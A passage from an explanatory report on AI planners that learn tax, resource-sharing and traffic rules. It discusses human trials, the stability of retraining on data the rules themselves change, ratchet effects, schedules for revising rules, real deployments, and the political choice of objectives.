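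This evidence is encouraging but thin. Zheng and colleagues ran two batches of games with fewer than 60 players each, and each of the two results comes from a single batch. They also dropped 14 of the 125 games because total output was below 1,000 coins, which they took as a sign of connection problems or idle players. A tax that made people give up would also lower output, so this filter could hide the failure the trial was supposed to detect.

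Some players blocked others from reaching wood and stone or trapped them in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do. Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of trade. Without trade, the trial also could not test whether high tax rates on top incomes lower the prices poorer people get for their materials, as they found in simulation.

### A rule trained to win votes

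Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained a planner to choose the rule that most players would vote for. Four people play an investment game for ten rounds. One receives 10 coins a round, and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10. Everyone decides how many coins to put into a shared fund, which grows by 60 per cent. A rule then divides the fund among the players.

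Suppose the three poorer players receive 4 coins each and contribute them all, while the rich player contributes 5 of their 10. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2. The table shows how three simple rules would divide it.

| Rule for dividing the fund | Rich player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

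Equal shares reward people who contribute nothing, because each coin a player puts in returns only 0.4 to that player. Sharing by coins contributed removes this problem but preserves inequality. Sharing by the fraction contributed treats poorer players more favorably, but the rich player ends the round with 8.9 coins, including the 5 held back, and would have kept 10 by contributing nothing. In an early experiment under this rule, the poorer players learned to contribute more while the rich player's contributions stayed flat.

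The researchers first collected games that people had played under a variety of rules. They trained neural networks on these records to predict each player's next contribution from the game so far. They also needed a model of voting, and found that the best guide to a player's vote was how much the player had received relative to their endowment (the coins they started each round with). The simulated players therefore voted for rule A over rule B with probability

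$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.4\,(Y_A - Y_B)}}$$

where $Y$ is the player's total payouts under a rule, each divided by the endowment. Koster and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the planner to win as many of these votes as possible against the rule based on fractions, which was the strongest of the simple rules in simulation. Finally they froze the learned rule and tested it on new people.

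The learned rule also rewards people for the fraction of their coins they contribute, but it returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. The planner had no memory of earlier rounds, so Koster and colleagues could plot the whole rule on a simple chart.

The main experiments had 4,776 British and American players, recruited through two crowdsourcing websites. A game took 20 to 30 minutes and paid up to £8. Nobody explained the rules for dividing the fund. Players practised with equal shares, played ten rounds under each of two rival rules, and voted for the one they preferred. Each rule's chance of being used for the last few paid rounds equalled its share of the group's votes, so players had a reason to vote honestly.

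| Rival to the learned rule | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction contributed | 54.5% |
| Rule learned from payoff-maximising players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 62.4% |

The closest contest against a simple rule had 1,744 votes, so the small lead is probably real, but it disappeared when the poorer players had the least. The human referees were 61 former players who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote they won.

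The comparison with payoff-maximising players is relevant to designing simulated citizens. A planner trained on such players gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, presumably because they had most of the votes. Real people in the rich role soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. When all four players had equal endowments, this planner's rule was about as popular as the one learned from human data, so the human data mattered mainly when people started out unequal.

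The trial avoided the central difficulty of taxation, which is that a tax authority has no exact measure of what people could earn. The planner had data on exactly how many coins each player held, and a rule that rewards people for the fraction they contribute needs that data.

In a follow-up, *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) started from a random rule and improved it over seven cycles, each time recruiting new players, updating the simulated ones and retraining the planner. The study involved 1,656 people and cost about $40,000. The final rule won 54.3 per cent of votes against the rule based on fractions, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Models of players from early cycles predicted later players' contributions and votes less well, which Balaguer and colleagues take as evidence that behaviour shifted as the rule changed. But the early models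 were also trained on less data, which may explain some of the difference.

### Keeping a common pool going

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, gave a planner a harder problem, in which one bad round could affect all later rounds. A shared pool starts with 200 units. Each round, the planner hands out units to four players, who keep some and return the rest. Returned units grow by 40 per cent, but the pool is capped at 200 and cannot recover once it reaches zero. If the planner hands out everything, players must return about 71 per cent to keep the pool the same size. The planner's objective was to maximise the total that players kept over 40 rounds.

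The final dataset covers 4,952 people in Britain and the United States, recruited through the website Prolific and paid about £15 an hour. The simple rules for comparison all had the form

$$e_i = w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

where $e_i$ is what player $i$ receives, $R$ is the size of the pool and $c_i$ is what the player returned in the last round. When $w$ is 1, everyone gets the same. When $w$ is 0, people get units in proportion to what they returned, so anyone who returns nothing is shut out for good.

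Forty groups played under each rule. Equal sharing usually emptied the pool, and only 5 per cent of groups reached the last round. Under the proportional rule, 60 per cent reached it, but never with all four players still receiving units. Under the learned rule, 65 per cent reached it, more than half of them with all four players still receiving units. Players under the learned rule kept about 150 per cent more than those under the proportional rule, and the amounts they kept were more equal. The learned rule often stopped giving units to players who returned too little, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer.

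The planner was a neural network with a memory, so nobody could have explained its rule to the players. Koster and colleagues noticed that it shared more equally when the pool was full, and built a formula that did the same:

$$w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

The researchers chose the exponent by testing many values on simulated players. When the pool holds 200 units, $w$ is 1, and a player who returned nothing in the last round still gets 50. At 190 units that player gets about 15, at 180 about 4, and at 150 almost nothing. The manager therefore gives to everyone when the pool is nearly full and otherwise favours those who returned the most. Players under this formula read a similar explanation, while those under the neural network were told only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible.

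In a second experiment, the researchers found no detectable difference between the formula and the network in how much players kept, and the formula led to less inequality. They then retrained the network on more data and tested each rule on 80 groups. Players kept somewhat more under the network, but the formula still led to less inequality. Players also rated the formula as fairer and easier to understand, and were keener to play under it again, though these ratings may partly reflect the better explanation of the formula. Even so, a government that wants a rule people can check may lose little by replacing a network with a formula.

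The simulated players predicted how people would behave under the formula, although their training data included no games played with it. Copying past behaviour worked here because the researchers had recorded people under many different rules, some of them random. The game also gave people only one decision per round, so the records already covered every kind of response they could make.

*Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) describes another planner, which recommended which players in a network should form or break links. Groups with the planner finished at 77.7 per cent cooperation, compared with 42.8 per cent in networks that stayed fixed. This planner was also lenient, and tried to get uncooperative players to cooperate instead of isolating them.

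### Responses that a short trial can miss

People need time to learn what a rule rewards. In a final common-pool experiment, groups played three games in a row under either the retrained network or the proportional rule. The amount players kept rose from the first game to the third under the network and fell under the proportional rule, so the first game alone would have understated the network's advantage. A short trial can also overstate an effect. Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025), in *From self-interest to collective action*, tested whether a suggested default amount changed how much people took from a common resource. It did at first, but people ended up taking about as much as those who had seen no default.

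Small stakes can also hide responses that larger ones would produce. Ignoring the small tax rise in the one-citizen example would cost a player only about 5 cents of a $10 bonus. A real taxpayer might lose hundreds of pounds by ignoring the change, and an adviser can spread the cost of avoiding the tax across many clients. If a scheme costs £100,000 to design and saves each client £500, no client would pay for it alone, but a thousand clients paying £200 each would cover the cost twice over. None of these games included advisers or let players hide their coins.

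Small trials also miss changes in prices and wages. If a few hundred people in a large city face a new tax on overtime, employers will not change their pay scales. If everyone faces it, employers may change them, which could affect even people who never work overtime.

People who know that a rule is temporary may respond to it more or less than they would to a permanent one. If a tax is tried for two years, people can easily delay a bonus until the trial ends, so the trial would overstate how much a permanent tax would reduce taxable income. But few people would emigrate or retrain because of a two-year tax, so the trial would understate those responses. Both errors can occur in the same data, and they won't necessarily cancel out.

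Finally, a small sample may contain none of the people who matter most. If one taxpayer in a thousand would leave the country, a trial with 640 people has a better than even chance of including none of them. Yet emigration could be the largest response to a tax that gets much of its revenue from a few high earners.

### Designing a better pilot

In a 2025 review, Tacchetti and colleagues say the field is largely at the proof-of-concept stage and its rules are not ready for real use. The Kenyan phone experiment came closer to real conditions because it followed people's ordinary phone use for weeks. A government that wanted to go further could deal with most of the gaps, though some remedies are expensive.

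Paying people to find loopholes is cheap and can start in the laboratory. The organisers could give some players more actions, such as splitting income with a friend, and pay them for every coin of tax they avoid. Other players could act as advisers who watch several groups and sell what they learn. All these players should be separate from the main sample, because the reward changes how they behave. The organisers can then show any trick that these players find to new players, count how many use it, and add the trick and an estimate of its popularity to the simulator.

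Outside the laboratory, the reward for reporting a loophole has to be worth more than keeping quiet about it. A company that expects to save £1 million a year from a loophole will not report it for £10,000. Retired tax officials and accountants without clients in the affected group have less to gain from keeping quiet.

Longer trials help most when analysts measure the response repeatedly. Suppose reported income falls by 3 per cent in the first year and by another 2.1 percentage points in the second. If each year's fall continues to be 70 per cent of the one before, the total will approach 10 per cent. Analysts would still need to keep measuring, because a loophole discovered in the fourth year would make this forecast wrong.

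To find out how much it matters that a trial is temporary, the government could vary how long it promises to keep the rule. It might guarantee the new schedule for two years to some randomly chosen people and for ten years to others. Any difference in the two groups' behavior in the first year would come from their expectations, because they face the same rates. The promise would need legal force, or people would not fully believe it.

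Capturing changes in prices and wages requires the government to assign the rule to whole regions at random. This costs a great deal of precision, because people in the same region share the same local economy. With $n$ people in total, $m$ in each region and a correlation of $\kappa$ between the outcomes of people in the same region, the trial is only as informative as one that assigned the rule separately to

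$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\kappa}$$

people. With 20 regions of 10,000 people and a correlation of just 0.01, the 200,000 participants are worth about 2,000. Using 40 regions of 5,000 would nearly double that, so more regions are better than bigger ones. They should also be far enough apart that people and firms can't easily avoid the rule by moving across a boundary.

The government can learn more by applying the new rule to everyone in some regions, a random half of people in others and nobody in the rest. In the half-treated regions, the new rule affects people still under the old one only by changing local prices, wages and habits. Comparing these people with those in untreated regions measures that indirect effect.

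A trial can also harm the people in it. Balaguer and colleagues warn that their method of learning from people under unfinished rules is suitable only where such experiments are safe, and suggest restricting the choice of rules in advance. A government could protect most people with a fixed payment based on their income from before the trial was announced, while leaving them with the new rate on each extra pound they earn. Fully refunding anyone who pays more under the trial rule than under the old one would remove the incentive that the trial is meant to test, since people with higher bills would in effect still face the old tax.

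## Changing the rule after it is in force

Once a rule is in force, the government gets new data on how people behave under it and will want to retrain its planner on those data. If the planner treats the new behaviour as fixed each time, retraining can lead to a poor rule or keep changing the rule indefinitely.

In the tax example, the citizen earns $1-t$ at tax rate $t$. A planner that sees an income of $z$ and treats it as fixed chooses a rate of $z/2$. The table shows what happens when the planner starts from no tax and retrains four times. In the last two columns, citizens can also move income out of the government's reach, so reported income is $1-3t$, or zero when $1-3t$ is negative.

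| Retraining | Rate, income $1-t$ | Payoff | Rate, reported income $1-3t$ | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.094 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 0.117 | 0 | 0 |
| Eventually | 0.333 | 0.111 | keeps swinging | |
| Best rate | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

In the first sequence, the planner reaches the best rate at the second retraining but then moves away from it, because it again treats the new income as fixed. In the second sequence, a rate of 0.5 leaves no income to tax, so the planner abolishes the tax. The income then returns, and the planner sets the rate to 0.5 again.

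### Stable rules and optimal rules

Researchers call a prediction or policy *performative* if it changes the thing it is about. *Performative Prediction* (2020) studied what happens when a predictor retrains on data that its own predictions have changed. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to planners that make a series of decisions. They write $V_{\pi'}^{\pi}$ for the total reward from policy $\pi$ in the environment that results when people respond to policy $\pi'$. A policy $\pi_S$ is *performatively stable* if

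$$\pi_S \in \arg\max_{\pi} V_{\pi_S}^{\pi}$$

so that retraining on the behaviour it produces returns the same policy. A policy $\pi_P$ is *performatively optimal* if

$$\pi_P \in \arg\max_{\pi} V_{\pi}^{\pi}$$

which means that it gives the best result once people's responses to it count. When income is $1-t$, the stable rate is 1/3 and the optimal rate is 0.25. When reported income is $1-3t$, there is a stable rate of 0.2, but retraining moves away from it unless it starts exactly there.

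A small example from Mandal and colleagues shows how retraining can lose a benefit. A planner takes action A with probability $\theta$ and action B otherwise. A earns a reward of $\tfrac12 - c\theta$ and B earns $\tfrac12 + c\theta$, where $c$ is a small positive number. A could represent inspecting factories and B leaving them alone. The more often the authority inspects, the fewer violations it finds, and the better factories behave when nobody comes. Inspecting a quarter of the time is optimal and earns $\tfrac12 + c/8$ on average. But in the records from that policy, leaving factories alone earns a higher reward than inspecting them, so retraining ends the inspections, and the average falls to $\tfrac12$ and stays there.

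### When retraining settles

For a planner that makes a single choice, such as one tax rate, retraining converges if

$$\frac{s\beta}{\mu} < 1$$

Here $s$ is how far the data move when the rule changes by one unit, $\beta$ is how strongly the data affect the planner's preferred direction of change, and $\mu$ is how sharply the planner's score curves around the best choice. In the tax example, $\beta$ is 1 and $\mu$ is 2, so the ratio $s\beta/\mu$ is 1/2 when income is $1-t$ and 3/2 when reported income is $1-3t$. *Performative Prediction* shows that without this curvature, retraining may never settle, even if people respond very little.

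The condition is easier to meet if some people cannot respond. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if a share $\alpha$ of the data stays the same whatever the rule, the ratio falls to $(1-\alpha)s\beta/\mu$. If employers reported 40 per cent of income directly and that part did not respond to the tax, the ratio would fall from 1.5 to 0.9 and the swings would die out.

In reinforcement learning, a policy can also change which situations arise later. Mandal and colleagues describe a policy by $d$, a list of how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. Their main assumption is that rewards $r$ and the probabilities $P$ of moving between states change smoothly with $d$:

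$$\|r_d - r_{d'}\| \le \epsilon_r\|d-d'\|, \qquad \|P_d - P_{d'}\| \le \epsilon_p\|d-d'\|$$

They also subtract a penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|d\|^2$, which favours policies that spread their visits and actions evenly. With $S$ states and discount factor $\gamma$, they prove that retraining converges to a stable policy for the penalised objective if

$$\lambda > \frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\epsilon_r + 5S\epsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}$$

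With only ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, the penalty has to exceed about 2 million. If no single reward is larger than 1, the total return cannot exceed 10, so the penalty would almost entirely determine the planner's choices.

The theorem gives a sufficient condition for convergence, and retraining converged with much smaller penalties in Mandal and colleagues' experiments. In those experiments, one agent steered a figure across a grid while other agents could override its moves. With $\lambda$ at 1, retraining converged when the other agents changed their behaviour gradually but not when they changed it sharply.

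A penalty also changes the rate that retraining settles on. When reported income is $1-3t$, subtracting $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}t^2$ from the planner's payoff makes retraining converge to a rate of $1/(5+\lambda)$ for any $\lambda$ above 1. If $\lambda$ is 3, this is the best rate, 0.125, because the penalty exactly replaces the lost revenue that the planner ignores. But to choose 3, a government would need to know how people respond, and then it could calculate the best rate directly.

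Mandal and colleagues also prove that the stable policy approaches the optimal one as the sensitivities shrink towards zero. This result is reassuring mainly where people hardly respond to the rule.

### Conditions that real populations break

People may not respond smoothly to a change in the rule if they can rearrange their affairs to avoid it. In the earlier example of a tax shelter that costs 0.18, the citizen pays tax when the rate is below 0.2 and shelters all income when it is above. No rate is stable, because any rate below 0.2 leads the planner to choose at least 0.4, which drives all income into the shelter and brings the rate back to zero. In a large population, people switch at different rates, which smooths the total response, but the total can still jump if an adviser sells one scheme to thousands of clients.

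Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, drops the smoothness assumption by letting the planner draw its policy at random from a mixture. In the shelter example, the planner could choose a rate just below 0.2 half the time and just above it the other half. Average taxable income is then 0.4, for which 0.2 is the best fixed rate, so the mixture is stable. The planner's average payoff is 0.04, but it would get 0.118 by committing to a rate of 0.19.

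For a series of decisions, Mandal proves that mixtures can always reach *local* stability, which means that no small change in the policy looks worthwhile given the states it now visits. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. *Global* stability, which means that no alternative policy of any kind looks worthwhile, may be impossible. Even under a weaker assumption than smoothness, a gap can remain however long training lasts. A planner might therefore settle on a rule that looks best in familiar conditions and miss a better one that would lead the economy into unfamiliar conditions.

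Learning from samples also requires *overlap*, which means that the policy in force must already visit, reasonably often, the states and actions that a better policy would use. A government with one published tax schedule does not meet this condition, because its records contain no taxpayers who face other rates. It could meet the condition by setting different rates in different regions.

### People who adjust slowly

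Mandal and colleagues assume that people adapt fully before the next retraining. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) assume that this year's behaviour depends on both the current policy and last year's behaviour. The strength of the policy's influence is $\iota$, and the strength of past behaviour's influence is $\epsilon$. Both must be below 1, so that behaviour settles under an unchanged policy, whatever the starting behaviour.

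That condition fails when people's response to a rule continues after the rule has changed. Someone who emigrated to avoid a high tax may not return when the rate falls, and a tax shelter remains available once advisers have designed it.

Rank and colleagues compare three schedules. The planner can retrain every round, wait several rounds and retrain on only the latest data, or wait and retrain on data from all the rounds, with more weight on recent ones. Waiting lets behaviour settle and requires fewer retrainings, though perhaps more rounds in total. If people make 30 per cent of their remaining adjustment each year, it takes nine years for less than 5 per cent to remain. In grid experiments, combining data from several rounds converged fastest, but each run lasted about 12,000 rounds, which is too many for a government that changes its taxes once a year.

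Waiting can also bring back the swings. Suppose reported income moves 30 per cent of the way towards $1-3t$ each year. A planner that retrains every year observes only part of each response, so it makes smaller corrections, and the rate settles near 0.2 within about five years. If the planner waits for people to adjust fully, the rate again swings between 0 and 0.5. A government that waits should therefore also limit how far the rate can move at each revision. Smaller steps would stop the swings, but the rate would still settle at 0.2, where the payoff is 0.04, rather than at 0.125.

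### Aiming at the optimal rule

To find the optimal rule, the planner has to compare rules after people have responded to each. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, do this by changing the policy slightly in opposite directions, letting the environment respond each time, and moving the policy in the direction that gave the better result. In the tax example with reported income $1-3t$, ordinary retraining would keep the rate at its stable value of 0.2. A planner using Chen and Huang's method would try 0.19 and 0.21, get payoffs of 0.0456 and 0.0336, and therefore cut the rate.

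Chen and Huang prove that their method gets as close as desired to the optimal policy for an objective with a penalty of strength $\lambda$. The responses must be smooth, as before, and the speed at which they change must also vary smoothly. Every state must come up with at least some minimum frequency under every policy, which is implausible for rare events such as pandemics. The penalty must also be strong enough:

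$$\lambda \ge \frac{a\,(\epsilon_p+\epsilon_r+S_p+S_r)}{b - c\,(\epsilon_p+S_p)}$$

where $\epsilon_p$ and $\epsilon_r$ again limit how strongly the environment responds to a change of policy, and $S_p$ and $S_r$ limit how fast the strength of that response can itself vary from one policy to the next. The letters $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for positive constants that depend on the problem. The denominator must be positive, so the guarantee disappears if people respond too strongly or too abruptly.

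The method also needs many policy evaluations, and halving the permitted error requires about 16 times as many. A government would have to put each trial policy into force and wait for citizens to respond, so the method is more suitable for a simulator.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a condition for searching directly when the planner makes a single choice. In the notation above, the condition includes $\mu - 2s\beta > 0$, which guarantees that the search has no false peaks. A direct search can still work when this inequality fails. For example, when reported income is $1-3t$, the left side is −4, but the payoff $t-4t^2$ has only one peak.

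A government may do better to measure how citizens respond and then recalculate the rule. Two similar regions with tax rates of 0.1 and 0.2 would report incomes of 0.7 and 0.4. If the response is linear, the government can work out from these two figures that reported income is $1-3t$ at tax rate $t$ and that the best rate is 0.125, which repeated retraining would never reach.

### People who manage what the planner learns

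These methods assume that people respond to the rule they face now. People who expect their conduct this year to determine next year's rule may hide how much they can earn or how much they would pay. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) studies it in centrally planned economies, where factory managers produced less than they could because a good year would bring a tougher target.

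Suppose a consultant can earn a high income or a modest one. After tax, and allowing for the extra effort, the high income is worth £50,000 a year to her and the modest one £42,000. The government cannot see her ability, but if she earns the high income this year, it will add a personal charge of £15,000 next year. She values next year's money at 90 per cent of this year's.

| Choice in the first year | Value of year 1 | Value of year 2 | Total in today's money |
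|---|---|---|---|
| Earn the high income and face the charge | £50,000 | £35,000 | £81,500 |
| Earn the modest income, then the high one | £42,000 | £50,000 | £87,000 |
| Earn the high income, with a binding promise of no charge | £50,000 | £50,000 | £95,000 |

Without a binding promise, she hides her ability in the first year. The planner collects less tax, and in its data she appears unable to earn more. If the charge lasted for life, revealing her ability would gain her £8,000 this year but cost her about £135,000 in today's money.

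In Freixas and colleagues' two-period model, the planner may have to pay more per unit of output in the first period than it otherwise would, to persuade productive firms to reveal that they are productive. Laffont and Tirole (1988) found in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* that no first-period scheme in their model could make everyone reveal their ability.

The effect may be weaker for income tax. Berliant and Ledyard (2011), in *Optimal Dynamic Nonlinear Income Taxes with No Commitment*, note that a government which cares about taxpayers has less reason to take everything it can from those who reveal their ability. If able people all pretended to be low earners, the government might also be unable to raise the revenue it needs. In their two-period model, people typically reveal their ability even though they know that a personal charge will follow. But they cite a 1984 result by Roberts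 that people never do so if the relationship between government and taxpayers has no end.

Most income taxes avoid much of the problem because one person's earnings barely affect future rates. The danger is greater when a planner sets separate rules for a few large parties, such as regulated firms, hospitals or local governments. Brett and Weymark, in *Optimal nonlinear taxation of income and savings without commitment*, write that the ratchet effect would vanish if the government could commit to forgetting what it learned each year, but they do not think the promise would be credible.

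Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, propose making the planner slower to use what it learns. If each round's payoff is between 0 and 1 and the planner waits $D$ rounds before using any observation, nobody can gain more than

$$\frac{\gamma^{D}}{1-\gamma}$$

by misleading it, where $\gamma$ is now the citizen's discount factor. The delay may have to be very long. In the earlier trial, a citizen who pretended to be more responsive lost 0.02 at once and gained 0.066 in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.9, pretending would stop paying only if the new rate took 34 periods to arrive.

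Collecting more data may not help either. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (2020) models someone who can boost their apparent performance to stay in a relationship with an observer. When both sides become very patient, the observer ends up as if it had no information, because the incentive to mislead grows faster than the benefit of waiting.

*Turning the Ratchet* (Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei, 2024) describes a more practical source of commitment. In its model, an employer deals with many workers, who reveal their ability at different times and receive extra pay for a while afterwards. If the employer breaks its promise to one worker, the others see it and stop revealing anything. When everyone is patient, the employer keeps its word as long as the information still to come is worth more than the promised rewards cost. A regulator could create a similar incentive for itself by publishing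 how it treats each firm after a good year.

### How often to revise

In *Position* (2026), Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi argue that systems should never stop learning, because the world keeps changing after training ends. They cite the ride-hailing company Lyft, which let its system for matching drivers with passengers keep learning from live results. This brought in more than $30 million of extra revenue a year. Lyft's team tested the system extensively first, and wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

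Lyft learns quickly whether a match worked, whereas detailed income tax data can take years to arrive. Another problem is that a planner that updates faster than people adapt becomes the follower (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021, *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*). People then choose their behaviour to get the reaction they want from the planner. Ride-hailing drivers, for example, have logged off together to create a shortage, then returned when the algorithm raised fares.

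Zrnic and colleagues show that this reversal can benefit both sides in some prediction problems, but it hurts both in the original tax example. If taxpayers acted together and knew that the planner would always set the rate at half their income, they would earn 0.5 and face a rate of 0.25. The government would get 0.0625 and the citizen 0.25, compared with 0.125 and 0.281 when the government commits.

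A fixed rule avoids these games and lets people plan, but any mistakes in it remain. A contingent rule, published as a formula that people can check, also adjusts to foreseeable changes such as a rise in unemployment. The formula should depend on figures that the people affected cannot easily alter, such as those from an independent survey. Closing a loophole that nobody foresaw requires revising either kind of rule.

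The tax example gives a rough idea of how long to wait between revisions. If people expect the government to reset the rate whenever it likes, it gets 0.111 a year instead of 0.125, a loss of about 0.014. If it commits to 0.25 and a new loophole reduces reported income to $1-3t$, its payoff falls to zero, which is 0.0625 below the best it could get. Suppose the chance of such a loophole appearing is 5 per cent a year. A rule that lasts $N$ years would run, on average, for half that time after the loophole appeared, so the expected loss is about

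$$0.05 \times \frac{N}{2} \times 0.0625$$

a year. This stays below 0.014 until $N$ reaches about nine. If the chance is 20 per cent, the limit is about two years.

For a tax or benefit, the best arrangement is probably a published formula that is revised every few years. The planner can keep learning in a simulator between revisions without changing the rule. At each revision, analysts should measure people's responses again before retraining the planner.

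### Signals for revision or withdrawal

Some problems cannot wait for the scheduled date. The government can announce in advance which signals will lead to an early change.

| What analysts see | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reported income stays outside the forecast range for two years | People respond more or less than the simulator predicted | Measure the response again and revise early |
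| One kind of income shrinks while a lightly taxed kind grows | Relabelling | Close the gap in the law before changing the rate |
| The planner's proposed changes keep reversing without getting smaller | The planner is reacting to its own effects | Keep the rule and stop retraining |
| Many records are nearly identical | Manipulated data | Stop using those records for training |
| People's incomes fall below a minimum set in advance | The rule is causing serious harm | Withdraw it |

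Changes in the planner's proposals can show early on whether the rate will swing endlessly. In the first tax sequence, the rate changes by +0.5, −0.25 and +0.125, each half the size of the one before. In the second, it changes by +0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. If the changes do not shrink, more retraining will not help.

A single year's figures can make a rule appear to be failing when it is not. When British high earners brought £16 billion of income forward, they made the next year's income look unusually low. If a fall in reported income were enough to end a tax, the people who pay it would also have a reason to report less for a year. A comparison over several years with similar people under another rule is harder to manipulate.

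The government should also choose a replacement rule before it needs one. If it goes back to the old rule, that rule may no longer work as it did, because people may keep using the shelters they found under the new one.

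## Who chooses the objective and who may enact a learned rule

Very few governments have put a learned rule into force. The clearest example is in Tennessee, where a policy trained by reinforcement learning has set legal speed limits on a major highway since 8 March 2024.

### What governments do now

*Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a speed-limit system covering 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville. Every 30 seconds, the system chooses a limit between 30 and 70 miles per hour at each of 67 points along the road. The state transport department's *I-24 SMART Corridor* (TDOT, 2023) calls the limits "Regulatory not Advisory", which means drivers have to obey them.

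The policy learned in a traffic simulator. Its reward combined three aims: avoiding high limits in congested traffic, slowing cars gradually before a queue, and letting people drive fast when the road is clear. During training, 5 per cent of the simulated drivers complied with the signs, and the drivers did not learn. Leaving out strategic behaviour probably matters less here than for a tax, because a driver can do little about a speed limit except obey or ignore it.

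The state's own evaluation found that crashes fell from 18.4 to 15.8 a month when the variable limits were active, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026). That figure compares variable limits with none, so it does not measure what the learning added. Zhang and colleagues compared the learned policy with the hand-written algorithm it replaced. The learned policy correctly warned drivers of slow traffic 88.6 per cent of the time, a 14 per cent improvement, and reacted to unexpected congestion with 75 per cent less delay.

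Greece used reinforcement learning at its borders in 2020, but officials still made the rules. A system called Eva ran from 6 August to 30 October and handled travellers from more than 40,000 households a day, according to INFORMS's *Interpretable O.R. for High stakes Decisions*. Eva chose which arrivals to test for COVID-19, and Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* reports that it found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have. The government used Eva's estimates of infection rates when deciding which countries' travellers needed a negative test before entry.

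No government appears to have enacted a tax or benefit rule learned this way, though this is hard to confirm because US federal agencies alone reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025 (GovExec, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026). For health restrictions, Bolshov and Chumachenko (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control*, found 13 studies that trained a planner to choose measures such as lockdowns. The planners usually beat simpler rules in simulation, but according to the review, researchers still need to test them on new outbreaks.

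Some governments use simulated citizens only for advice. GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public* describes Echo, an app in which officials paste a draft announcement and see how language-model personas based on transcripts of real focus groups might react. When the team tried a budget announcement that promised to share the cost of raising low wages for three years, a small-business persona objected to the cost, and another persona asked what would change once the money stopped. GovTech Singapore calls such reactions "hypotheses, not conclusions" and uses them to prepare better focus groups. If a persona is wrong, officials may waste time on a question that nobody would have asked, but the error does not directly change policy.

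### Why the objective is a political choice

In *AI is changing the policy cycle*, van de Laar writes that simulation can help to "take some of the politics out of policy choice", but that AI cannot decide what is fair. When a planner learns the policy, much of the politics moves to the choice of objective.

In the AI Economist, the ranking of two existing kinds of tax depended on how Zheng and colleagues measured welfare, so someone had to choose a measure before the simulation could be used to rank them. The Saez tax always beat the US federal schedule on average utility weighted towards the poor, but often lost to it on equality multiplied by productivity.

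The epidemic planners that Bolshov and Chumachenko reviewed also had different objectives. Eleven of the 13 studies weighed illness against social or economic harm, which some measured by lost output and others by the strictness of the rules. One of the eleven also counted the psychological burden of restrictions. The remaining two studies rewarded the planner only for reducing infection. In one of these, the planner decided when to close schools, and only a fixed limit on closures accounted for the harm of closing them.

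A small example shows how much can depend on the objective. Suppose a population has three groups of equal size, and a planner has found three rules. The table shows each group's after-tax income per person, in thousands of pounds. The last column shows the AI Economist's measure, equality times productivity, calculated as if each group were one person.

| Rule | Poorest | Middle | Richest | Total | Equality times productivity |
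|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low tax | 10 | 30 | 80 | 120 | 50 |
| Aid to the poorest | 18 | 28 | 50 | 96 | 64 |
| Credit for middle incomes | 12 | 38 | 52 | 102 | 62 |

A planner that maximises total income would choose the low tax, and one that maximises equality times productivity would choose aid to the poorest. In a vote, the middle-income credit would beat either of the other two by two groups to one. Moving from any of these rules to another makes at least one group worse off, so more computing power would not help to choose between them.

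### Officials, voters or a menu of options

Elected officials are the obvious people to choose the objective, because voters can remove them. But a planner needs exact weights, and politicians may prefer to keep their priorities vague. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026), which draws on experience inside the British government, describes policymakers who avoid measurable results that might later embarrass them.

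Officials may also approve weights without knowing what rules they will produce. In the pandemic version of the AI Economist, quadrupling the weight on health in the federal government's objective raised its average payments to citizens more than a hundredfold. A minister who agreed to "put more weight on health" would probably not expect that. Officials should therefore see the rules that different weights produce before choosing the weights.

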